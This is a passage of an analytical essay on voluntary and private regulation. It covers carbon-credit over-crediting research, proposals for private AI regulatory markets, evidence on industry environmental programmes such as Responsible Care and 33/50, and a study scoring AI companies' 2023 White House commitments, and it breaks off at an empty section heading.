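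CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished the day after the letter, and the White House appears not to have released it since. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a separate document, the White House accord of September.

Keeping the rules secret started a new public argument about the secrecy itself, so AI remained a political issue, but it also made the content of the rules much harder to debate. In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the institute's Aya Ibrahim points out that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of tests it has never seen. Someone who thinks the government tolerates too much hacking ability in a new model can't find out how much it tolerates.

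## How carbon markets turn political choices into market procedures

In the voluntary carbon market, companies buy credits to make up for their own emissions. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Outsiders can download most of the market's rules, unlike the White House's framework for AI models, which they can't read. The market involves political choices about who should cut emissions and at whose expense, but these are easy to miss because they are made in calculation methods that few people outside the trade have reason to read.

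### How a forest becomes a credit

A developer starts with a project, such as protecting a forest from logging, and picks a calculation method that a crediting programme has approved. (Verra, an American non-profit, runs the largest private programme.) The developer then estimates the baseline, which is what the forest would emit without the project. While the project runs, the developer monitors the forest, and an outside auditor verifies the figures. The programme issues credits into a public registry, and the developer sells them, often through a broker. A company that wants to count a credit against its emissions retires it in the registry so that nobody can use it again. The company can then claim, for example, that its coffee is "carbon neutral".

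The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Project emissions are those that still occur with the project in place. Leakage is any rise in emissions that the project causes elsewhere, for instance when loggers move to the next valley. Satellites and field surveys can measure project emissions fairly well, but nobody can measure the baseline, which is the emissions that would have occurred without the project.

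Suppose a developer says that a forest would emit 100,000 tonnes over five years without protection. With the project it emits 60,000, and the developer reports no leakage, so it sells 40,000 credits. If the forest would really have emitted only 70,000 tonnes without protection, the project saved 10,000. The other 30,000 credits lack additionality, the property of an emission reduction that would not have happened without the payment. If there was also leakage, because loggers moved next door and released 5,000 tonnes that nobody counted, the real saving was only 5,000 tonnes.

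The sale's effect on the climate also depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. Suppose a cement company buys all 40,000 credits, but the forest project saved only 10,000 tonnes, with no leakage. Emissions are 10,000 tonnes lower if the company would otherwise have done nothing, but 30,000 tonnes higher if it would have cut 40,000 tonnes at its own kilns.

Thales West, who studies forest credits, points out in Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* that the more "catastrophic" the deforestation a developer predicts, the more credits the developer can claim. The buyer has little reason to object, since a credit that reflects no real reduction in deforestation lets the buyer make the same claim as one that does. The auditor should object but has a conflict of interest, because the developer usually pays for the audit.

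### How many credits are real

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) searched nearly 65,000 studies for those that had tested projects against a credible comparison, such as similar land or households outside the project, and found 14, covering 2,346 projects. They applied the results to 972 million credits, about a fifth of all ever issued, and estimated that 812 million of them, or about five in six, probably represented no real emission reduction.

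| Project type | Who issued the credits | Estimated share that was real |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant | UN schemes | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | Verra | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | UN schemes | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | Mostly Verra, the private Gold Standard and a UN scheme | 11% |
| Better management of American forests | California's state programme | 0% |
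| Wind power in China | A UN scheme | 0% |

The American forests show how a credit can represent no climate benefit even if nobody lies. The programme often set the baseline at the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. If the average is 100 tonnes and an owner who logs lightly already has 130, the owner can earn 30 credits a hectare without changing anything. Owners like this had the most to gain from joining, and one study of 90 projects found that the enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades. A similar selection effect can make a green club look more effective than it is.

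Chinese wind farms that received carbon credit revenue were no less profitable than those that did not, so developers would probably have built them anyway. In India, researchers randomly gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in firewood use between the two groups. Four in ten households with a new stove also kept using their old one. Most programmes estimate stove use partly from surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants. The method least likely to inflate the figures measured fuel use directly.

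The two zeros in the table may be slightly too low. Probst and colleagues entered zero where studies found no statistically significant reduction, but a statistical test can miss a small real effect. However, several of the studies didn't check for leakage, which would lower the shares. The assessment also found no suitable studies of some project types, such as capturing methane from landfills.

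The middle column is evidence against blaming private rule-making alone, because governments can also write bad baselines. Public bodies ran the schemes behind both zeros and the best result.

### What happened in the forests

Forest protection has attracted the most argument. West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, examined 26 project sites in six countries. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a blend of unprotected areas weighted to resemble the site before the project began. The blend's later losses then stood in for what would have happened without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. According to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), 18 of the sites had published enough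 about their baselines for the team to check their credits, and about 94 per cent of those credits did not represent real reductions. (REDD+ is the international name for schemes that pay people to protect forests.)

Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects that the sample was small, since Verra's registry had 93 such projects. Although Verra earns fees from issuing credits, the objection is fair. It is also limited, because a small sample makes an estimate less precise but not necessarily too low.

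The choice of comparison area also matters. When two research teams assessed the same 26 projects, one estimated that 10.5 per cent of the credits were real and the other 18.5 per cent, and they often disagreed about individual forests. A buyer can be fairly sure that these credits were badly inflated as a group, but much less sure about any one project.

Later, larger studies have confirmed the overselling but assessed the projects more favourably. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19 per cent met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*, though many of the rest made partial gains.

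*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* combines six evaluations of 44 projects. Most had reduced deforestation, but together they had claimed 10.7 times the reduction that the independent estimates supported. Julia Jones, one of the researchers, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". These findings can be consistent with West's result, because a modest real reduction can fail a significance test at a single site and still be detectable when researchers pool many sites.

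The same synthesis attributes the overselling to how developers chose comparison areas and modelled future clearing, so sharper satellite images would not have prevented it. Under recent reforms, people with no stake in the project set the baseline, and developers have fewer methods to choose from. The synthesis treats these reforms as essential but insufficient, and says that programmes should certify reductions afterwards against a credible control. In the worked example, the programme would wait, observe that similar unprotected forests had emitted 70,000 tonnes, and issue 10,000 credits. The developer would have to pay for five years of forest protection without knowing how many credits it would earn.

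### Choices inside the calculation

Even a perfectly measured credit does not settle who should cut emissions. If a cement company can buy a one-tonne credit from a forest project for $10 instead of spending $100 to cut a tonne at its own kiln, it will probably buy the credit. The atmosphere is no worse off as long as the credit is real, but the kiln's neighbours still breathe its dust, and families near the forest may have to give up land they had planned to farm. The neighbours could object if a council were debating a limit on the kiln, but they have no part in the sale of a credit.

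A forest baseline is also a prediction about local people. A developer who predicts that villagers would have cleared half the forest earns money by stopping them, and may or may not share it with them. CounterPunch's *Why Big Carbon Offsets Often Fail* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on a report by the campaign group Corporate Accountability, describes a Colombian project on land that is 97 per cent Indigenous territory and raises doubts about whether the residents freely consented. Communities can choose such projects and may need the income, so the percentage doesn't show that anyone overrode the residents. Even an accurate count of the tonnes of carbon saved would leave open whether they had agreed.

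A cookstove project in Myanmar received the first credits under the Paris Agreement's new UN-supervised market in February 2026. Down To Earth's *First UN carbon credits under Paris Agreement face scrutiny* (2026) reports that campaign groups want the credits suspended. Auditors had interviewed people remotely because the area was too dangerous to visit, and an earlier analysis found that the project may have received more than 14 times as many credits as it should have under the previous UN scheme. Fuel meters could help correct the number of credits. But the groups also object that the project's main government partner is a ministry controlled by the military junta, and buyers would still have to decide whether to accept that even if fuel use were measured accurately.

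Under "net zero", carbon stored in trees counts as cancelling carbon from chimneys. Trees burn and die, so programmes hold some credits back in a "buffer pool" and cancel them when a forest loses its carbon. UPR's *Forest carbon credits may be underestimating climate risks, study finds* (2026) reports that the pool of the largest forest programme in the contiguous United States is only about 16 per cent of the size it needs to be. The programme sets aside too small a share of its credits, and many of its projects are in places with a high risk of fire, such as California and Oregon. It could fix this by enlarging the pool. Deciding how long a tree must stand to cancel carbon dioxide that affects the climate for centuries is harder, because the answer depends partly on how much risk companies today may leave to future generations.

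Specialists seem to be arguing less about whether companies should use carbon credits at all. Mark Kenber of VCMI, a body that advises companies on using credits, and Kaya Axelsson of the research group Oxford Net Zero used to take opposing positions. In *The carbon credits debate is finally shifting* (2026), they write that they now largely agree on how companies should use credits. Critics of depoliticisation would expect this shift from "whether" to "how", but it doesn't prove them right. Kenber and Axelsson may simply have persuaded each other, and the groups protesting about Myanmar have not joined the consensus.

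### The market's defenders

Defenders say that credits lower the cost of protecting the climate and bring money to places that lack it. Sam Jackson of Ecologi, a company that helps businesses invest in credits, makes both points in BusinessGreen's *How to build a credible carbon credit portfolio* (2026). The cost argument holds if the credits are sound. The cement company could buy ten credits for the $100 it would spend to cut one tonne at its kiln. If three quarters of the credits represent no real reduction, each real tonne costs $40, which is still cheaper than cutting it at the kiln, as long as the company buys four credits for every tonne it wants to cancel. But if developers have sold 10.7 credits for every real tonne, that tonne costs $107, and the company would do better to fix its kiln.

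The argument about finance is stronger. Some forests would probably have lost more trees without the market, and Jones and a colleague warned in 2023 that companies might stop funding conservation for fear of being accused of greenwashing. A company could instead pay to protect a forest without claiming to have offset its emissions. Nobody would then need a precise baseline to justify a "neutral" label, though some companies might pay less without the label.

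Many researchers who found the problems also want to repair the market. iDiv, the German research centre where one of Tang's co-authors works, says the aim is to fix REDD+ rather than abandon it. Malte Toetzke, who worked on the assessment with Probst, suggests in a Technical University of Munich release (TUM, 2024) that programmes should credit only projects that are hard to finance otherwise. Credits would then cost more, which would push companies to cut more of their own emissions.

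Another idea is to give buyers better information. Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, in *Improving carbon credit markets*, look for ways to close the gap between what sellers and buyers know. But buyers may not be seeking the greatest climate benefit for their money. In a study of more than 7,200 sales between 2018 and 2024, described in MIT Sloan's *Carbon credit prices driven more by buyer identity than climate impact* (2026), the buyer's identity explained 62 per cent of the variation in price. Forest and cookstove credits, which independent assessors rated poorly, cost from two to more than four times as much as more reliable credits from waste management or industrial efficiency. Forest credits kept their premium even after journalists exposed serious problems with them.

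Some buyers may reasonably value wildlife or cleaner kitchens as well as carbon. But if many mainly want an attractive story, better ratings alone won't eliminate bad credits, so programmes will have to refuse to issue them.

Strict programmes could resolve most complaints about credits with no real climate benefit and reserves that are too small. But they would not help people living near the kiln, and might make their case harder to argue, because a company with flawless credits could truthfully say it had followed every rule.

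### What European law lets companies claim

The European Union has settled part of the question of what counts as neutral by legislation. Since 27 September 2026, it has banned sellers from telling consumers, on the basis of offsets, that a product is climate neutral or has a reduced climate impact. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) justifies the ban on the ground that lowering emissions over a product's own life and offsetting them elsewhere "are not equivalent", so better credits would not lift it. Companies may still advertise that they pay for carbon projects if the advertising is not misleading. The absolute ban covers only claims about products, so a company that calls itself carbon neutral faces the more general rules on misleading claims.

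The same directive restricts vague words such as "green" and "eco-friendly". A promise such as "net zero by 2050" now needs a detailed public plan with resources behind it, and an independent expert must check progress regularly. Lufthansa has renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare", according to Legal 500's *The Green Claims Directive Is Dead* (2026).

A second law, the Green Claims Directive, would have set out how companies must prove the environmental claims they are still allowed to make. The European Commission's March 2023 proposal would have required them to rely on recognised scientific evidence, consider a product's whole life and have an independent body verify the claim. Critics said this would burden businesses too heavily, and in June 2025 the final round of negotiations was cancelled. On 4 November 2026 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal within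 six months because it was unlikely to win enough support from member states. Loyens & Loeff's *ESG Update* (2026) notes that the proposal remains formally pending until the Commission completes the withdrawal, though some lawyers already call it dead.

The consumer law is unaffected. A week later the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would keep the ban on neutrality claims based on offsets, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU behåller regler mot greenwashing* (2026).

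The EU has therefore kept a rule on what a label may mean and is dropping the detailed procedure for checking claims. For people who worry about depoliticisation, the rule is probably the more important of the two, because elected legislators settled a political question in public. But Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that honest companies have no clear way to prove that a claim is true. National authorities and courts will have to decide what counts as enough evidence, and they may disagree. Some companies may decide that it is safest to say nothing, which would leave shoppers unable to reward real improvements.

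### Regulatory markets for AI

Hadfield and Clark want to divide AI regulation in a similar way, with the public setting the goal and a market finding the methods. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.) A government would first set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. It would then license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Every bank would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. One might write rules and send inspectors, while another might build software that samples a bank's transactions. The government would audit the regulators to make sure they achieved its goals.

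Unlike the carbon market and AI developers' safety frameworks, this system would not let companies opt out, and it would let a legislature decide how much harm was acceptable. Whether the legislature did so would depend on how it worded the required outcomes. Hadfield and Clark also allow broader outcomes, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents in self-driving cars or no "unjustifiable" difference between groups in hiring. Private regulators would then decide much of what is reasonable or justifiable, and they would have to choose between the same conflicting ideas of fairness that software for testing bias can't reconcile.

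A public goal also isn't enough if nobody can check whether it has been met. The UN schemes had the public goal of cutting emissions, but they issued millions of credits that represented no real cuts because developers could choose favourable assumptions about an unobservable baseline. Competition between private AI regulators could fail in the same way. If the government can count the fraudulent transactions, companies will look for the cheapest regulator that keeps the number down, but if it can't measure the outcome, they may look for the most lenient one.

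The worst risks from AI are hard to observe because they are rare. Suppose a government will accept one AI disaster per century, and a careless private regulator allows an average of one every 20 years. The careless regulator still has about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster in its first decade, compared with about 90 per cent for one that meets the target. The government could therefore learn little from ten years without a disaster about which kind it had licensed. It would have to judge the regulators' tests instead, which requires the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack.

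Regulatory markets therefore look most promising for frequent harms that officials can count, like fraud or car accidents. For rarer harms, a government could require private regulators to publish their tests and report near misses. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so officials would have data to compare before anyone was hurt.

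## Whether voluntary environmental programmes reduce pollution

Pollution is easier to count than rare disasters because factories release it every day. Since 1987, American manufacturers have had to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers have used it to compare companies that joined voluntary schemes with companies that stayed out. This comparison is difficult because the two groups already differed before anyone joined.

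### Who joins

Selection effects can make a scheme look better or worse than it is. It can look worse if companies with bad records join, whether for protection from critics or to learn from cleaner rivals, because their pollution may stay high even if the scheme helps a little.

One way to deal with this is to choose the comparison group carefully. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, a study of an Ohio scheme, Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They then compared the change in each group's emissions, a method called difference-in-differences. If members' emissions fell from 100 tonnes to 80 while their matches' fell from 90 to 75, the scheme's estimated effect would be a reduction of 5 tonnes, not 20.

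Comparing changes in pollution between companies that joined a scheme and companies that didn't shows the scheme's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers can also match companies only on recorded characteristics, such as size and industry, and not on unrecorded ones, such as how much a plant manager cares about the local river.

### Responsible Care and the memory of Bhopal

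In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to improve its own reputation while others remained careless.

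The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, suppliers' and customers' handling of products, and relations with nearby communities. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices.

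The codes specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

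Some scholars still expected voluntary programmes to reduce pollution. Executives met often, so those from lagging firms might feel ashamed in front of their peers, pick up new values or learn cheaper ways to cut waste. Others expected symbolic compliance, in which firms would visibly adopt the commitment without the conduct it was meant to produce. Membership could even reduce the pressure on a dirty firm, because it looked like the other members to outsiders.

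### Members improved more slowly

King and Lenox tested these predictions in 2000 with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The programme had 130 members in their sample in 1990 and 160 by 1996. These were mostly large companies, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals with lower legal thresholds for reporting a spill. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

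Companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not. They also polluted more for their size and sector. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that stayed out.

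The finding that members did worse is not very secure. When King and Lenox removed permanent differences between firms by comparing each firm only with itself over time, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This test had little statistical power, because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox could conclude with more confidence that membership had not made companies improve faster.

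In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They criticised the earlier study for relying on plants' own figures for changes in output. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth was supposed to enter 0.8, but some might enter 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's main improvement was to deal with selection by using an instrumental variable, something that pushes a plant into the programme but does not affect its pollution in any other way. In their example, local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Having to do that work anyway makes it cheaper for Dow to join Responsible Care, and because whole companies join, Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute less, so any change there is more likely to come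 from the programme. The method fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this, but such checks can't rule it out.

On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants owned by non-members. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-members'. The average plant was cutting this figure by about 6 per cent a year, so joining offset roughly a year of reductions. The two researchers later estimated the increase at about 15 per cent, using more plants and a revised method.

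These results depend heavily on the statistical correction. In the raw averages, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000, and non-members' by only 2.6 per cent. A trade association could quote those figures accurately to suggest that the programme worked. It is probably right to discount these averages, since a few very dirty plants can dominate them, but a reader who doubts the New Jersey argument has reason to doubt the 7 to 9 per cent as well. The two studies use different methods and agree that the programme did not noticeably help. That is a safer conclusion than the claim that it did harm.

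Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary programmes, published between 1999 and 2007. In Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall suggested that members might do worse than non-members because companies outside a programme may set themselves harder goals. A member of Responsible Care could satisfy the code with any reduction, however small.

### Certification arrives

In a draft paper, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities in 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, decided to require members to get certificates from outside auditors. The system began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew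 its certificate every three years.

Critics of the velvet glove had asked for this reform. In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined whether members' plants had fewer or less severe accidents after certification. They found no significant average effect across 1,136 facilities.

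Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially a reduction in accidents, which are rare. But there is also reason to expect little change, because auditors check whether a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not whether its emissions are low. A company with modest goals and good paperwork can pass. Who hires and pays the auditor may also matter, as an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat showed.

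### The 33/50 programme

The Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme was much more specific than Responsible Care. It named 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, and aimed to cut national releases and waste transfers of them by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. From March 1991 the agency wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies. Nearly 1,300 companies joined, only 13 per cent of those eligible, but they accounted for over 60 per cent of the pollution. Companies could choose their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them or dropping out.

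The 33/50 programme met its final goal a year early. Total releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 672 million in 1995, according to the EPA's *33/50 Program* (1999). Members cut theirs by 64 per cent, while non-members cut theirs by 40 per cent.

The programme cannot have caused all of these reductions, because they were counted from 1988, before it began. Companies with measurable pledges promised to cut 370 million pounds, but they had already cut 164 million by the end of 1990, before they had received a letter. Congress's auditors at the GAO (1994) found that, of the reductions reported by 1992, about 40 per cent had occurred before the programme began and non-members had made about 26 per cent.

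The EPA's final figures allow a rough difference-in-differences calculation.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Releases and transfers in 1988 (million pounds) | 935 | 562 |
| In 1990 | 743 | 522 |
| In 1995 | 338 | 335 |
| Average fall per year, 1988–1990 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Average fall per year, 1990–1995 | 14.6% | 8.5% |

The total fell by 824 million pounds between 1988 and 1995, and members made 406 million pounds of that cut after 1990. At the non-members' rate, they would have cut about 266 million in those years, so the difference between the two groups could explain at most some 140 million pounds, or 17 per cent of the total reduction. But members had already been cutting faster before the programme existed. Once it began, their annual rate of reduction rose by 3.8 percentage points, while non-members' rose by 4.9, so on this measure membership did not speed up reductions.

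That calculation is crude, because members may have made their cheapest cuts early. More careful studies disagree with one another. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and concluded that public recognition and the hope of avoiding regulation gave companies strong reasons to join. Griffiths and colleagues report that members in that study cut their toxic releases by more than non-members. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, used a sample from 19 industry groups and attributed the fall in releases to a trend that would have continued without the programme.

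When a parent company joined, some of its plants made their own commitments and others did not. In a later study, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 2,034 plants belonging to 197 such companies and found no link between a plant's commitment and its emissions. Comparing plants within the same companies removes many differences between companies, but it might miss the effect of a programme that worked through head office, since a chief executive could order cuts at every plant.

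Part of the reduction was also due to legal requirements. One of the 17 chemicals, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damages the ozone layer, and the United States was banning its production under an international treaty. Its releases fell from 201 million pounds to less than 25 million by 1995, which accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction. At least one study that excluded the ozone-depleting chemicals found that membership was associated with higher emissions.

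Some evidence still favours the programme. Releases of the targeted chemicals, excluding those that deplete ozone, fell by 40 per cent between 1990 and 1995, while releases of untargeted chemicals fell by 25 per cent. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act may explain part of the gap. But the EPA also wrote to thousands of companies that never joined, telling them which chemicals the government was worried about. If non-members responded too, a comparison between members and non-members would miss the effect.

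In 2007, Ohio invited 100 of its largest polluters to join a voluntary scheme called Tox-Minus, and 44 did. Griffiths and colleagues found that the invited plants cut their air emissions significantly, whether or not they joined. An invitation from a regulator may therefore reduce emissions more than the scheme itself.

### ISO 14001 and obeying the law

The most favourable evidence concerns ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. To be certified, a facility must show an outside auditor that it has an environmental policy, goals, procedures for reaching them and regular reviews. The standard sets no limits on emissions.

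In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities had better compliance records than they would have had without certification. The result held after they accounted for each facility's past compliance and for the possibility that law-abiding facilities were more likely to seek certification. Their companion study of over 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords*, also examined emissions. Vidovic and colleagues report that it found larger reductions at certified facilities.

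Better compliance is valuable where inspectors rarely visit, but it does not necessarily reduce pollution. A plant may break the law by missing a reporting deadline or failing to maintain a monitor. Management systems are good at preventing such mistakes, but a plant that complies fully can still emit as much as its permit allows.

It is hard to explain why certification seems to have helped under ISO 14001 but not under Responsible Care, which modelled its audits on the same standard. One possible reason is that facilities usually chose ISO 14001, whereas the chemical association required every member to be certified, and managers who want a system are more likely to use it. If so, some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 is a selection effect that the statistics did not fully remove. Another possible reason is that by 2005 the law already required most of what Responsible Care did, so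 the audits could add little.

### What separates the stronger programmes from the weaker ones

King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry runs to check its own plants. One scholar credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable sanction. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the sanction may not be the only reason for the institute's reported success.

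Incentives and penalties seem to matter less in climate programmes than this comparison suggests. Resources (2007), the magazine of an American research institute, summarised case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Denmark refunded almost all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an efficiency agreement, and companies that broke the agreement had to repay the refund. Studies found that these agreements cut energy use or emissions by 2 to 8 per cent. Energy programmes with weak incentives did worse, but even the best programmes achieved cuts of less than 10 per cent. Strong incentives mainly persuaded more companies to take part. This still helps, because a 5 per cent cut by participants lowers an industry's emissions by 4.5 per cent if they produce 90 per cent of the total, but by only 1 per cent if they produce 20 per cent.

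The effect of a threatened law is hard to detect by comparing a programme's members with non-members, because the law would bind both. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of a programme for metal-finishing firms in which the threat of regulation helped to explain pollution reductions by both groups. If members do no better than non-members, the programme may have failed, or both groups may have been responding to the same threat. In the second case, the threat caused the reductions, and a programme without it would probably achieve little.

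Judging whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution requires mandatory public data. Without the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, companies' own accounts would be almost the only evidence on Responsible Care and 33/50. Voluntary reporting is a poor substitute. According to research that Griffiths and colleagues cite, emissions rose among participants in the US Department of Energy's voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions, while they fell among non-participants.

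### Climate targets that came due

Many companies set their first climate targets for 2020. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published in Nature Climate Change, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended that year. About 60 per cent met their targets, 88 companies (9 per cent) missed them, and 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on them without announcing an outcome.

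The 60 per cent success rate is weak evidence of the targets' effect, because companies chose their own targets and some will have promised what they expected to do anyway. The pandemic also cut many companies' emissions in 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu found that companies had gained better press and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets. When companies missed them, neither their share prices nor their ratings suffered noticeably, and the press covered only three of the 88 failures. The theory of green clubs depends on outsiders withdrawing their goodwill when a member breaks its word, but very few outsiders noticed these failures.

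Outside approval of a company's emissions target may help. A 2026 study of Canadian companies found lower emissions from their own operations only where the Science Based Targets initiative had validated the target. This may be because a promise needs an outside check on its content, which Responsible Care's auditors did not provide. It could also be a selection effect, since companies already planning deep cuts have the least reason to avoid strict validation.

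### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks emit little themselves but lend to companies that emit a great deal. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. Membership later passed 140 banks.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used European bank lending records to study the effects of banks' net zero commitments. The banks that made these commitments tended to be large and to already have more loans to polluting industries, just as dirtier chemical firms tended to join Responsible Care. They reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without commitments reduced theirs about as much.

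Some Republican politicians in the United States argued that the banks were colluding against oil and coal companies, and threatened them with investigations and the loss of state business. The six largest American banks left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, around the time Donald Trump returned to office. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and in October the members voted to end the alliance as a membership body and keep only its guidance.

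In this case, politicians used legal threats to push banks to do less, although supporters of voluntary commitments often assume that such threats push companies to do more. A bank could escape the threats by leaving the alliance, with no penalty beyond some bad publicity. Many of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets, but each can now revise them without answering to the others.

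## Whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

AI safety has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, so anyone checking whether AI companies keep their promises has to rely mostly on what the companies publish. The companies can also rewrite most of their promises without anyone else's agreement, as banks can now do with their climate targets.

### The White House commitments of 2023

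In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in a three-page document. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody was assigned to check that they did.

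In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. They scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers assigned the 480 scores separately and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

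| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangers | 35% |
| Sharing information | Tell one another and governments about risks | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 23% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Watermarking | Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
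| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Support safety teams and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Apply AI to problems such as cancer, and educate the public | 35% |

Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

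Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero, but its company-by-company scores average 23 per cent, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from one company, Palantir, which has full marks in the company-by-company scores but counts as a zero in the summary.

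### What the scores leave open

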